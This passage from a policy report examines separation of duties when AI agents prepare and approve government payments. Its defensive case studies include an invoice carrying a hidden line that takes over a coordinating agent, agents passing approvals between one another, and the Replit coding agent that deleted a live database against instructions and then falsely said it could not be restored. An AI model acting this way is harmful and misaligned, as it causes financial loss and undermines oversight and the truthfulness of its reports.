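In this split, each of the four working agents holds one duty, but the coordinating agent can direct all of them, so *E(u)* for the coordinating agent is the whole of *T*. It holds no permission in the payment system, so a reviewer who lists that system's users would not see it. An attacker who takes control of it through a hidden line in an invoice can have the other agents create a false supplier, draft a payment, certify it and mark the ledger as matched.

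To restore the separation of duties, the officer has to certify in person, and the reconciliation agent has to stop taking instructions from the coordinating agent. The reconciliation agent could start at a fixed time each day and get its data directly from the bank and the ledger. The coordinating agent can then influence only the steps that create payees and draft schedules.

Now suppose a developer sets up the reconciliation agent by copying the drafting agent's configuration, including its login. The two agents still have different names and instructions, but their shared account can both draft and reconcile. The coordinating agent directs the drafting agent, so it can now reach three of the four duties. This does not break the formal rule, because the coordinating agent still cannot reach certification, but it is dangerous. Whoever controls the shared login can draft a false payment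 and, if the officer misses it, hide it in the reconciliation.

The rule against one agent covering the whole task is therefore only a minimum, and an agency should also restrict smaller combinations of duties. Li and colleagues do this in a four-step purchasing example, where at least three users must take part and nobody may both order goods and authorise payment for them. For the payment in the table, a reasonable policy would separate certification from the two preparatory duties, and reconciliation from the other three. One agent could still create a payee and draft a payment to it, so the certifying officer would have to check any new supplier against something that no agent involved in preparing the payment wrote, such as the signed contract.

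Given a list of who can direct whom, an ordinary program can run these checks. In an office with 200 principals, it takes 200 comparisons to test that none of them can complete a task alone, 19,900 to test every pair, and about 1.3 million to test every group of three. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows a method that is always fast, but the small group sizes that payment offices need to test are manageable. Finding out who can direct whom is likely to be harder, because no payment system records it.

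### When agents create other agents

Agents can also split a task among sub-agents that they create themselves. Kovrr's *Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, warns that one run of a workflow can create and abandon hundreds of unregistered sub-agents. It also warns that a sub-agent inherits its parent's full access unless somebody restricts it.

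Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a system from Amazon that limits this inheritance. A person grants authority to the first agent, and every agent can pass on some or all of its authority to the agents it creates. The researchers give a computer-checked proof that a new agent's authority never exceeds its parent's and that no agent can grant authority to itself. This also makes the formal rule easier to apply, because an auditor can test the parent and ignore the hundreds of temporary agents below it.

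Narrowing the authority an agent passes on does not by itself separate duties. An agent that can both draft and certify could create one sub-agent for drafting and another for certifying. Each would have less authority than its parent, but together they would complete the payment on its instructions. Narrowing also does not help when an agent sends a request to another agent that has its own authority. The coordinating agent in the table, for example, has no permissions to pass on.

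An agency can catch both problems by examining the whole chain of work. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* recommends assessing the combined actions of several agents. The evidence may be missing, though. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That* observes that logs can show that one service called another without showing that anyone authorised the delegation. An agency should therefore write down the permitted paths before it connects the agents, and block all others.

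### Whether one agent can check another

Industry guidance is divided on whether agents can provide separation of duties. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites Microsoft guidance that recommends several agents where work crosses a compliance boundary, and gives the example of financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The argument for this is reasonable, because an agent that can only prepare transactions cannot release one, whatever goes wrong inside it.

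Critics reply that a second agent may not be an effective check. Kovrr argues that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other, which a human cannot do. In its example, one agent drafts a payment instruction, another validates the format, and a third submits whatever has been validated. Each permission passes an access review, but together they let the agents make payments without anyone having granted them that authority.

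Kovrr exaggerates the contrast between agents and people. An employee can also borrow a colleague's password or pressure a subordinate, and the European Union's rule against verification by a subordinate exists because of such pressure. But agents can do this faster. Kovrr also confuses checking a payment's format with approving the payment in its example. If the third agent submits everything with a valid format, nobody has approved anything, and adding another agent to check the format would not change that.

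NHIMG, an industry publisher on the identities of AI agents and other software, calls separation of duties cosmetic if an agent can change the policy, imitate the approver or reuse the same secret. An agency can test its setup by having the drafting agent try to call the approving agent, edit its instructions and log in with its key. All three attempts should fail. Kovrr similarly recommends allowing no path of delegation from any proposing agent to any approving agent.

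If those tests succeed, the two sides disagree about less than they seem to. Separate agents then limit the damage from a stolen key or one agent's mistake, but separate permissions do not ensure that the approving agent will notice a bad payment. Amazon's L3M has a second model review risky actions. Eisenach and colleagues describe this review as an extra layer of defence and rely on fixed limits on each agent's access as the real boundary.

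There is little evidence on how often agents route approvals through each other. Kovrr gives no example involving a payment. Jing tested a system that separates planning, approval, execution and audit, but left collusion between agents out of the experiments. In the Government Technology column *Why Agentic AI Needs Controls*, Palacio argues from experience with county government systems that no AI system should set its own objectives, approve its own actions or validate its own outputs. This standard is hard to apply because it can be unclear when two agents are really one system.

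### A shared owner, model or orchestrator

Two agents with separate logins can still share an owner, a model or an orchestrator (the software that assigns work to agents and carries messages between them). Each kind of sharing weakens the separation in a different way.

An employee who owns both agents can direct both, so the duties are not divided. For ordinary accounts, Simon and Zurko recommend grouping all the principals that belong to one user, because an organisation has to divide duties between users, not just principals. The same grouping works for agents, provided the register lists their owners. Two agents with the same owner still offer some protection against accidents, because a mistake by the drafting agent does not give it the power to approve, but they offer none against a dishonest owner or a thief who takes over the owner's account. The owners should also be in different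 reporting lines, or one manager could direct both.

Agents that share a model can still have separate permissions, which satisfies the formal rule. But they also share the model's weaknesses, and a vendor update can change both agents on the same day. In *Agentic Separation of duties*, ctoadvisor asks how independent agents are when they share a model and a permissions system, and remarks that "changing prompts is not the same as changing incentives". That is a fair warning, although incentives matter less for agents than for employees. Dividing a payment makes a clerk less tempted to steal, but it doesn't have that effect on an agent, which gains nothing from theft.

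A shared orchestrator is probably the worst of the three, because it can undo the separation without anyone misusing a permission. It controls what the approving agent sees, so it could show that agent the correct bank account and send a different one to the payment system. It could also report an approval that never happened. If it stores both agents' keys, it can act as either of them, so *E(u)* for the orchestrator includes everything either agent can do.

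An agency can keep a shared orchestrator for routine work if approvals bypass it. The approver would read the schedule directly from the payment system and return its decision the same way, using a key that the orchestrator never holds. The orchestrator could still delay a payment or fail to request approval, but it could not forge an approval.

### Separating those who change an agent from those who run it

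Anyone who can change an agent can direct it. An employee who has no access to the payment system but can edit the drafting agent's prompt can use that agent to do anything it is able to do. In the formal rule, *R(u)* must therefore include every agent whose code, prompt, model or reference documents *u* can change.

The same concern arose with ordinary software before language models existed. Katzke and Ruthberg's report bars an application's programmer from using it on the live system. Otherwise a programmer could add an exception for one supplier and then submit that supplier's invoices. Clark and Wilson also barred whoever certifies a program from running it. Simon and Zurko noticed that Clark and Wilson's model did not record who had certified each program, so the security administrator had to remember. The register should therefore name, for each version of an agent, the employee who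 changed it and the different employee who released it.

Editing an agent's prompt can look like ordinary office work, but it can change the payment process without changing any code. Someone on a policy team might add the line "treat repairs under $5,000 as inspected", and thousands of payments would go forward without an inspection report. An agency should put prompts through the same steps as code, so that one employee writes the change, another tests and releases it, and neither operates the agent on live payments.

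Reference documents need similar treatment, because agents act on what they read there. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, give the hypothetical example of a procurement agent that approves a vendor under an outdated risk threshold because a search returned the old policy. In their system, a steward reviews each document, and agents read only published versions. The system can detect tampering but not prevent it, so the agency still has to limit who can write to the store. Amazon's L3M is stricter about some files. An agent may edit a file of build instructions, but only a person can approve it, and any later edit cancels the approval.

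Model versions are the hardest to control because the vendor often decides when to change them. An agency can ask for a fixed version and treat each new one like any other release. If the vendor will not offer one, it can change how payments are prepared without anyone in the agency agreeing.

These steps slow down urgent repairs. If the drafting agent starts duplicating salary payments on payday, a developer may have a fix within minutes but have to wait because the employee who approves releases is on leave. The agency could let the developer restore the last tested version without approval, since that introduces nothing new, and require a second person for any other change.

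Without this separation, a coding agent from the company Replit was able to delete a live database in July 2025. The database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said that this should never have been possible.

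The agent had been told not to change anything, but its connection allowed it to delete everything, and the instruction did not stop it. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, and by working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. One incident at a small business does not show how often such failures occur, but it is direct evidence about an AI agent, which is rare in this field. Payment offices should expect this kind of accident if a coding agent can reach live data. An agent that repairs payment software should work on a copy with invented payees and have no credentials for the real system. A separate release program can install the repair after an employee has approved it.

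### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan provides an older example of one system performing a whole sequence of duties. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which was ordinary software, not an AI agent. MiDAS looked for signs of benefit fraud, decided whether people had committed it, and started collecting the money along with penalties of up to four times the amount.

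MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported each quarter, and it could spread a person's earnings evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned about $460 a week, even while unemployed. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could find that they had committed fraud. The state then took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

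The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings made between October 2013 and the autumn of 2015. MiDAS made 40,195 of them without human involvement, and 85 percent of those were wrong. Of the 22,589 findings that involved people, 44 percent were wrong. In total, roughly 44,000 findings, or 70 percent, were wrong. The often-quoted error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings. The state stopped making findings by computer alone, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

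These error rates do not predict how an AI agent would perform. MiDAS failed largely because of a crude formula and unread messages, and an agent might handle both better. The difference between 85 and 44 percent does not measure the value of human review either, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

The way the errors spread is more relevant to agents. One system could detect, decide and collect, so a false assumption about someone's weekly earnings could lead to a deduction from their wages without anyone having to confirm the assumption. Adding people helped less than one might hope, perhaps because they used the same averaged figures. Clark and Wilson's reason for separating duties suggests a better arrangement, in which a different office must ask the employer for the actual weekly wages before the state takes any money.

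## The second approver: when two approvals are better than one

Michigan's human reviewers may have shared the computer's mistakes, a weakness any second approval can have. A second approval catches a bad payment only if the second approver notices something the first one missed, and it stops a thief only if stealing one official's login does not also give the thief the other's. NIST's dual authorization control requires approval by two people, so an agency can meet it with two people who make the same mistakes.

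### What independence is worth

Suppose each approver misses 5 percent of bad payments. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a given bad payment with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Out of 10,000 bad payments, one approver would let through 500 and the pair would let through 25.

In practice the misses are usually related, because some bad payments are harder to spot than others. A forged invoice that fools one careful clerk will probably fool the next. The correlation *r* measures this overlap. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when two equally accurate approvers always miss the same payments. If each misses a bad payment with probability *p*, the chance that both miss it is:

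*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. With *p* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.6, the result is 0.0025 + 0.0285, or 3.1 percent. The pair lets through 310 of the 10,000 bad payments, about 12 times as many as independent approvers would. When the first approver misses a bad payment, the second catches it only 38 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent if the two were independent.

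One better approver can therefore stop more bad payments than two ordinary ones. An approver who misses 3 percent of bad payments would let through 300, slightly fewer than the correlated pair.

The calculation also assumes that people are as careful in a pair as they are alone. An official may check less closely knowing that a colleague will also check. If this raises each approver's miss rate from 5 to 8 percent, then at *r* = 0.6 the pair lets through 5.1 percent of bad payments, slightly more than the 5 percent that one approver working alone would miss. Two approvers also delay more good payments. If each wrongly rejects 2 percent of them, and these errors are unrelated, almost 4 percent are held up.

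A person and an agent will usually have different miss rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, in which *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The joint miss rate can never exceed that of the better approver. In their example, one approver errs 10 percent of the time and the other 5 percent. The joint rate is 0.5 percent if the errors are independent, but it could be as high as 5 percent. An agency that has only tested each approver separately therefore does not know how well the pair will work.

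### Whether different models make different mistakes

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that an agency gains only a little independence by running its two approving agents on models from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem. The 60 percent covers only questions that both models got wrong. It does not measure how often that happens, so it is not a value of *r*.

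Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 sentence pairs with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, and the three most correlated pairs of models each combined models from different companies. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

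This task resembles one part of payment review, deciding whether an inspection report supports an invoice. If each approver missed 5 percent of bad payments, and their errors had a correlation of 0.39, 2.1 percent of bad payments would get past both. But 0.39 is only a rough guide for payments, because the correlation between yes-or-no outcomes depends partly on how common errors are. The models in this test were wrong about a third of the time, and the test included many sentences on which people disagreed.

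Kohli also estimated that panels of human annotators were about twice as independent as the models. Two officials who learned the same software in the same office may be less independent than those annotators.

Adding a third or fourth model seems to help little. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 maths problems, and every model failed the same 17, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 would fail only about 2.3 percent. An agency that uses *r* for two agents to predict the results of five may therefore underestimate how often all five will fail together.

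Majority voting can be less accurate than relying on the best single model. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A payment office could try to use this by holding every payment that any model objects to, but then one mistaken model could delay a good payment.

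The experiment by Gorbett and colleagues is the closest in form to a second approval. Two models separately accept or reject the same statement, and the dangerous outcome is that both accept a false one. The researchers tested 15 models that anyone can download, on five sets of statements. Before any correction, both models in a pair accepted 30.2 percent of the false statements, partly because the models tended to say yes. Correcting for this tendency reduced the figure to 13.3 percent. A payment office should look for the same tendency, since an agent that approves nearly everything will appear to be right almost always.

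Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to judge the statements from the models' internal activity. Pairs of these classifiers accepted only 9.1 percent of the false statements, almost entirely because each classifier was more accurate, not because their errors overlapped less. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered shared acceptance of false statements only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. This suggests that an agency should consider an approving model's accuracy before considering which company made it. The models answered without reasoning first or looking anything up, so an agent that opens the contract might do better.

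*Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking tasks, is closer to payments in content. In one equipment-financing task, all four models replaced a reviewer's note and lost its statement that the supporting documents were already attached. Three models did this in all eight attempts and the fourth in seven, so a second agent running on another of these models would have been a poor check on that mistake. One model, Opus, also overpaid the suppliers by $21,320 in five of its eight attempts, and a different model might well have caught that. A pair of agents can therefore have a high *r* for one kind of error and a low *r* for another.

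Besides sharing the drafting agent's mistakes, an approving agent may favour drafts that resemble its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. All eight favoured their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. The effect was similar, at 1.27 places, when the researchers compared each company's models with all the others, but that average includes each model's rankings of its own answers.

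Approving a payment is more like scoring one answer than ranking eight, and the scores in the same experiment were mixed. Four models scored their own answers clearly higher than the other models did, two scored them about the same, and two scored them lower. The evidence for this bias in payment review is therefore weak, but avoiding it takes little effort. The approving agent can work from the invoice, the contract and the inspection report without reading the drafting agent's explanation. Leaving out the explanation also removes one way for agents to approve payments through each other.

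None of these experiments tested two agents reviewing real payments. An agency should assume an *r* of perhaps 0.4 to 0.6, rather than zero, until it has tested its own pair of agents on payments with known errors.

### People who check a machine's recommendations

US law requires a human certifying officer, so the most likely pairing is an agent that recommends and an official who approves. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. An officer who always follows the agent will miss every bad payment the agent misses, even if the officer's own judgement is good.

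The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A payment screen can easily create the first problem if approving takes one click while rejecting means writing a reason, phoning the supplier and explaining to a manager why the payment is late. The agency could make the two choices equally easy, for example by letting an officer send a payment back with one click and having somebody else phone the supplier.

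People do not always defer to machines. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and where other studies did find bias among such experts, it was much weaker. A certifying officer who knows the work and may have to repay a bad payment should therefore be more careful than an online worker. But the officer also sees hundreds of good recommendations for every bad one, and may stop checking them as a result.

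An agency can measure the problem among its own staff. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes a method for counting how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. A payment office could add test payments with known errors to an officer's work, record the officer's decision on each, and only then show the agent's recommendation. If officers often change correct rejections into approvals, the agency should stop treating their signatures as a separate check.

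Asking for the officer's decision first would also make the two approvals more independent in daily work. It takes longer because the officer has to read the file instead of a summary, so an agency can do it for only a small share of payments.

### Why officials certify schedules

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes about 1.3 billion payments a year. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take 10.8 million hours a year. That would require about 5,400 full-time reviewers, each working eight hours a day without breaks for 250 days. Requiring two human approvals per payment would double the number of reviewers.

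Thirty seconds is also too short to open a contract and compare it with an invoice. If each approval took five minutes, approving every payment once would occupy about 54,000 people. The nearly 1,600 certifying officers of 2007 would have about nine seconds for each of today's payments if they did nothing else.

Officials therefore certify schedules. For a monthly run of 50,000 pensions, an officer can compare the number of payments and the total with last month's and ask about any difference. This would catch a file submitted twice, but not a pension going to a thief's bank account, which changes neither figure. A second officer looking at the same two figures would miss it too, so for this kind of error *r* is close to 1.

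Risk-based review directs people's time to the payments most likely to be wrong, such as those to new suppliers, to recently changed bank accounts, or for unusual amounts. If software selected 1 percent of the 1.3 billion payments and officials spent five minutes on each, the work would require about 540 reviewers. An officer could then read the inspection report for a suspicious roof repair instead of glancing at a total. But the officer would still be liable for the other 99 percent, and would be relying on the software not to have missed any that needed review.

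Gorbett and colleagues tested a similar ranking. Their software took the statements that both classifiers in a pair had accepted and ranked them by how likely they were to be false. Across datasets, between 31 and 48 percent of the statements in the top tenth were false, compared with 5 to 18 percent in a random selection. The software did much worse on datasets it had not been trained on, though still better than chance. Payment software could have the same problem when a new type of fraud appears.

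Officials should also review some payments at random. A fraudster who learns that the software flags invoices above $10,000 can submit one for $9,900, but cannot use that knowledge to avoid a random review. Random reviews also let the agency estimate how many bad payments the software misses, which it cannot do by reviewing only the payments the software selects. Reviewing one payment in every thousand would mean 1.3 million reviews a year, or enough work for about 54 reviewers at five minutes per payment.

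### Citibank's three approvals

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Instead it sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. As its procedure required, one person entered the transaction, another checked it, and a senior manager gave final approval.

According to the federal trial court in New York, the loan software could make this interest payment only if staff entered the transaction as though Revlon were paying off the whole loan. To keep the principal (the amount Revlon had borrowed) inside the bank, they had to enter an internal account in three fields. They filled in only one, which all three people believed was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but this did not alert them because the interest was supposed to leave.

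The three approvers shared a false belief about what the screen meant, so their approvals were not independent in the way that mattered. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. The total leaving the bank was more than 100 times the expected amount, so somebody who saw only that total could have caught the error without understanding the software. An ordinary program could also have compared the two figures.

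Two AI agents could repeat this failure if both learned the procedure from the same unclear manual. An agency should therefore give the second approver different information from the first, such as the amount that will leave the account instead of the settings that produced it.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and in February 2021 the trial court ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed the ruling on September 8, 2022. According to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), one reason was that the lenders had strong signs of a mistake, such as Revlon's debt trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Citibank had settled with all ten lenders by December, according to the coverage listed in Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). The dispute took more than two years, even though the bank had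 noticed the error within a day and knew who had the money.

### Stolen approvals in Brazil

In April 2024, thieves used officials' stolen logins to issue payment orders in SIAFI, the system Brazil's federal government uses to pay its bills, so they did not need to mislead an approver. Correio Braziliense's *Segurança digital do governo em xeque* (2024) reported at least three attacks that month and the diversion of at least 14 million reais, or roughly $2.7 million.

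The Brazilian Treasury replied that nobody had hacked SIAFI, but that someone had misused irregularly obtained credentials, as Máximo (2024) reported for the state news agency. Both accounts can be true, because software working as designed will pay a thief who has the right logins.

TCU's *Aviso nº 41* (2025), a set of papers that Brazil's federal audit court sent to Congress, also describes the use of stolen credentials to divert public money. SIAFI had more than 80,000 users in over 1,000 offices, and its managers had to consider that any of those accounts might be compromised. The papers mention 14 million reais because lawmakers asked about that figure, but the court had not established the loss and was still waiting for the Treasury's incident report.

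When thieves steal logins, the protection from a second approval depends on the independence of the approvers' credentials rather than of their judgement. The same formula applies, with *p* as the chance that a thief has a particular official's login. If two officials use the same login page and receive the same fraudulent email, the thief may well get both logins.

Brazil responded by making logins harder to steal. Tesouro Nacional's *Comunicado aos usuários do sistema SIAFI sobre mudanças na forma de acesso* (2024) announced that users would no longer log in with a taxpayer number and password. From July 23, 2024, they needed a digital certificate, a file that proves who they are, according to TRE-RN's *Ata de reunião 4* (2024), minutes from a regional electoral court. UFPE's *Tutorial de acesso ao SIAFI para Assinatura de PAGAMENTOS*, a university's guide for officials who authorise spending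 and manage finances, shows one way to use the certificate, in which the official scans a code and enters the certificate's password on a phone.

A thief who has only a password can't complete these steps. But an official could undo this protection by storing the certificate on a server so that an AI agent can sign payments overnight. Anyone who took over the agent could then sign as the official. Better logins would not have prevented Citibank's mistaken payment either, because the people who approved it were authorized to do so.

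### Choosing approvers by amount and reversibility

A second approval is worth adding when it saves more money, on average, than it costs. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad, the agency loses the whole amount if nobody catches it, and a second approver's five-minute review costs $5. At the 5 percent miss rate used earlier, an independent second approver is worth the cost on payments above about $105,000. At *r* = 0.6, that threshold rises to about $263,000. For an agent that does the same review for five cents, also at *r* = 0.6, the threshold is about $2,600. If the agency can recover half of what it wrongly pays, all three thresholds double.

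These inputs are invented, and an agency should replace them with its own. They also leave out deterrence. A dishonest clerk may not dare to submit a false invoice if a colleague will read it, which is a good reason to keep two people on some smaller payments.

Reversibility depends more on the payee than on the payment method. If an agency overpays a supplier it uses every month, it can deduct the excess from the next invoice. It may never recover money sent to a new bank account that somebody empties the same day. The table combines reversibility with the amount at stake.

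| Payment | Two people | An agent and a person | Two agents on different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and reversible, such as a regular supplier's monthly bill | Usually costs more than it saves | The person reviews a random sample and whatever the agent flags | Reasonable, with a limit on the daily total |
| Small and hard to reverse, such as a first payment to a new account | Worth it if fraud is common | The person confirms the account with the payee and the agent checks the rest | Unsuitable, because a thief can divide a large theft into small payments |
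| Large and reversible, such as a transfer to another public agency | Worth it for the largest amounts | Suitable if the person decides before seeing the agent's advice | Useful as an extra check, but not as the approval |
| Large and hard to reverse, such as $10 million to a foreign supplier | Best, if the two people use different information | Not enough, though an agent can help by raising objections | Unsuitable |

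In the United States, two agents could approve a payment only before certification. Their approval would replace the earlier review by agency staff, or add a review where nobody checks payments individually.

The best argument for letting agents approve small, reversible payments is that people hardly look at many of them now. An agent that compares every $200 invoice with its contract may catch errors that an officer certifying a schedule of 5,000 invoices cannot see, even if the agent misses some. Suppliers might get paid sooner, and officials would have more time for large payments. Losses can also be limited. *ActWithin* (2026) proposes a way to put an upper bound on the wrong payments in a batch delegated to an agent, though its evaluation used simulated amounts and test money, and the bound depends on assumptions about how the limits are enforced.

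However, agents do not yet reliably follow approval rules. In nine *Bank-World* tasks, an agent had to obtain approval for a specific action and amount before carrying it out. Gemini broke this rule in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it acted, Sol in 13 of 63, Opus in 11 of 61, and Grok in none of 67. Five of Sol's violations were underpayments, each $20.47 below the approved amount. But an agent that ignores somebody else's approval might also ignore a limit on what it may approve itself.

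Small payments can add up to a large loss, too. If an agent misreads a discount clause and overpays by $30 on each of 100,000 invoices, the agency loses $3 million without making a single large payment. A team of clerks would probably make more varied mistakes, and one of them might ask a supervisor what the clause meant. Small overpayments may also go unnoticed for a long time, because recipients have little reason to complain.

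The argument for agent approval is strong enough only for payments to established suppliers whose bank details have not changed, in amounts the agency can deduct from a later invoice. Even small benefit payments should be excluded, because a pensioner may have spent an overpayment on rent before the agency asks for it back. The agency also needs a daily limit on the combined total its agents can approve, since a thief who gets 10,000 payments of $200 approved can steal $2 million.

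## Enforcing approvals outside the model

A daily limit on what agents may approve gives little protection if it is only written in an agent's instructions. The agent has to notice the limit, apply it correctly, and keep to it even when an invoice contains text intended to override it. A safer design lets the agent propose any payment but gives it no means of making one. A separate program makes the payment, but only after checking that an authorised person approved exactly that payment.

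### Why an instruction is not a control

A payment agent's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, might require it to get approval before sending more than $10,000. The model may disregard this rule because of a hidden instruction in an invoice, or overlook it even when the invoice is legitimate. The coding agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database had been told to change nothing.

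Jing measured how well models follow an instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Three commercial models from different companies received this instruction in the same system prompt, and each judged 150 proposed computer operations five times. Together they permitted 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations.

That figure counts a model's request for confirmation as permission, because an agent working alone might grant its own request. This is fair for an agent that runs overnight, but too harsh for an office where a clerk answers each request. But the models also asked for confirmation on harmless operations, one 28 percent of the time and another 63 percent. An official asked about most routine payments will probably stop reading the questions.

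The models were also inconsistent. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49 to 71 percent of the time, even at the setting that makes a model's answers least random. An auditor who tests such a control therefore learns little about how it will handle the same payment later.

When an agent breaks an instruction, there may be no sign that it did. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes agents at a simulated airline that violated the written policy while the booking software made the forbidden change and reported no error. Fixed checks before each change prevented some of these failures, and almost all of the improvement came from one rule about which bookings customers may cancel. A payment office might get much of the benefit from a few precise rules, although the replicated result comes from one small, older model.

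*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states the case for a policy gate as a theorem. If the gate contains no language model, always gives the same answer to the same request, and checks every action, then nothing the model writes can cause an action that the gate refuses. This is nearly true by definition, so the theorem is mainly useful as a list of conditions to check. An agency that puts a gate in front of its payment software but leaves the agent with a database password fails the third condition, because the agent can change a payment without going through the gate.

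### From request to payment

The design has four steps:

1. The agent submits a typed request, a form with fixed fields such as the supplier, invoice number, account number and amount.
2. The policy gate checks those fields against fixed rules and current records.
3. An approver signs a digest of the request, together with an expiry time and a one-time number.
4. The executor, a separate program that holds the only credentials for making payments, recomputes the digest and pays only if it matches.

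In a US agency, the approver could be the employee who approves the invoice, and the executor would add the payment to a draft schedule instead of releasing money. A certifying officer would still have to certify the schedule.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that software can check a typed request, which has named fields, more easily than the same action carried out through a graphical interface. An agency that lets an agent use the payment screens therefore loses much of this advantage. In *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026), the request also identifies the agent, its human owner and the policy version. The agent may attach its reasons, which can help an investigator later, but the gate ignores them.

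Jing's gate can allow a request, refuse it, or send it to a person, and it refuses the request if that person doesn't respond. For a roof repair, the gate's rules might require that the supplier is on the approved list, the amount is within the contract, and nobody has paid the invoice before.

The gate should also refuse when it cannot complete a check. Suppose a rule forbids payments to companies on a list of banned suppliers, and the list fails to load. Poorly designed software would find no match and allow the payment. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that avoids this by treating missing data as an error rather than as a "no". Agencies need to test this behaviour, because Jing's system failed safely in only 87.5 percent of tests that deliberately broke something, for example by removing the policy file.

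A digest is a short string that software computes from a piece of data. Changing one digit of the data produces a different string, and in practice nobody can find a second request with the same digest. The approver signs with a private key that the agent never holds. The executor then pays only if:

*the signature is valid, h*(*R*) = *d*, *t* < *e*, and *n* is unused

Here *R* is the request at the moment of payment, *h* is the digest function, *d* is the digest the approver signed, *t* is the current time, *e* is the expiry time, and *n* is the one-time number. The signature covers *d*, *e* and *n* together, so nobody can extend an approval without invalidating it. The executor marks *n* as used in the same step as the payment.

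The last check matters because a request can change after it passes the gate. Jing's first version compared a digest of the described action but not of the file that would run. In two of seven tests, a file altered after approval deleted a decoy. After the fix, none of the seven ran. In the larger benchmark, having the executor recheck the file raised the share of post-approval changes that were blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 percent.

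Banks already use approvals of this kind. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), customers approve many electronic payments with a single-use code that becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes. This shows that the method is practical at scale, though it was designed for people approving their own payments.

*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft, proposes a common format for approvals. It is a working document, not a standard. A named human signs the digest of one exact action along with the policy, the initiator, an expiry time and a one-time number. The August revision describes this as a receipt that people outside the operator's systems can check. That would suit government payments, where one agency approves a payment, another sends it, and an auditor from a third examines it.

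### A payment whose account changes after approval

Suppose an official approves $40,000 for the roofing company at 10:00. At noon, an agent that maintains the supplier file acts on a fraudulent letter and replaces the company's account number. The executor reaches the payment at 14:00, reads the current account from the supplier file and rebuilds the request. (The digests here are invented and shortened.)

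| Field | Approved at 10:00 | Rebuilt at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Roofing company, no. 3071 | Roofing company, no. 3071 |
| Invoice | 2231 | 2231 |
| Amount | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Account | Ending 4417 | Ending 9902 |
| Digest | 8f3a…d2 | c51e…07 |
| Expiry | 16:00 | 16:00 |
| One-time number | 58210 | 58210, unused |

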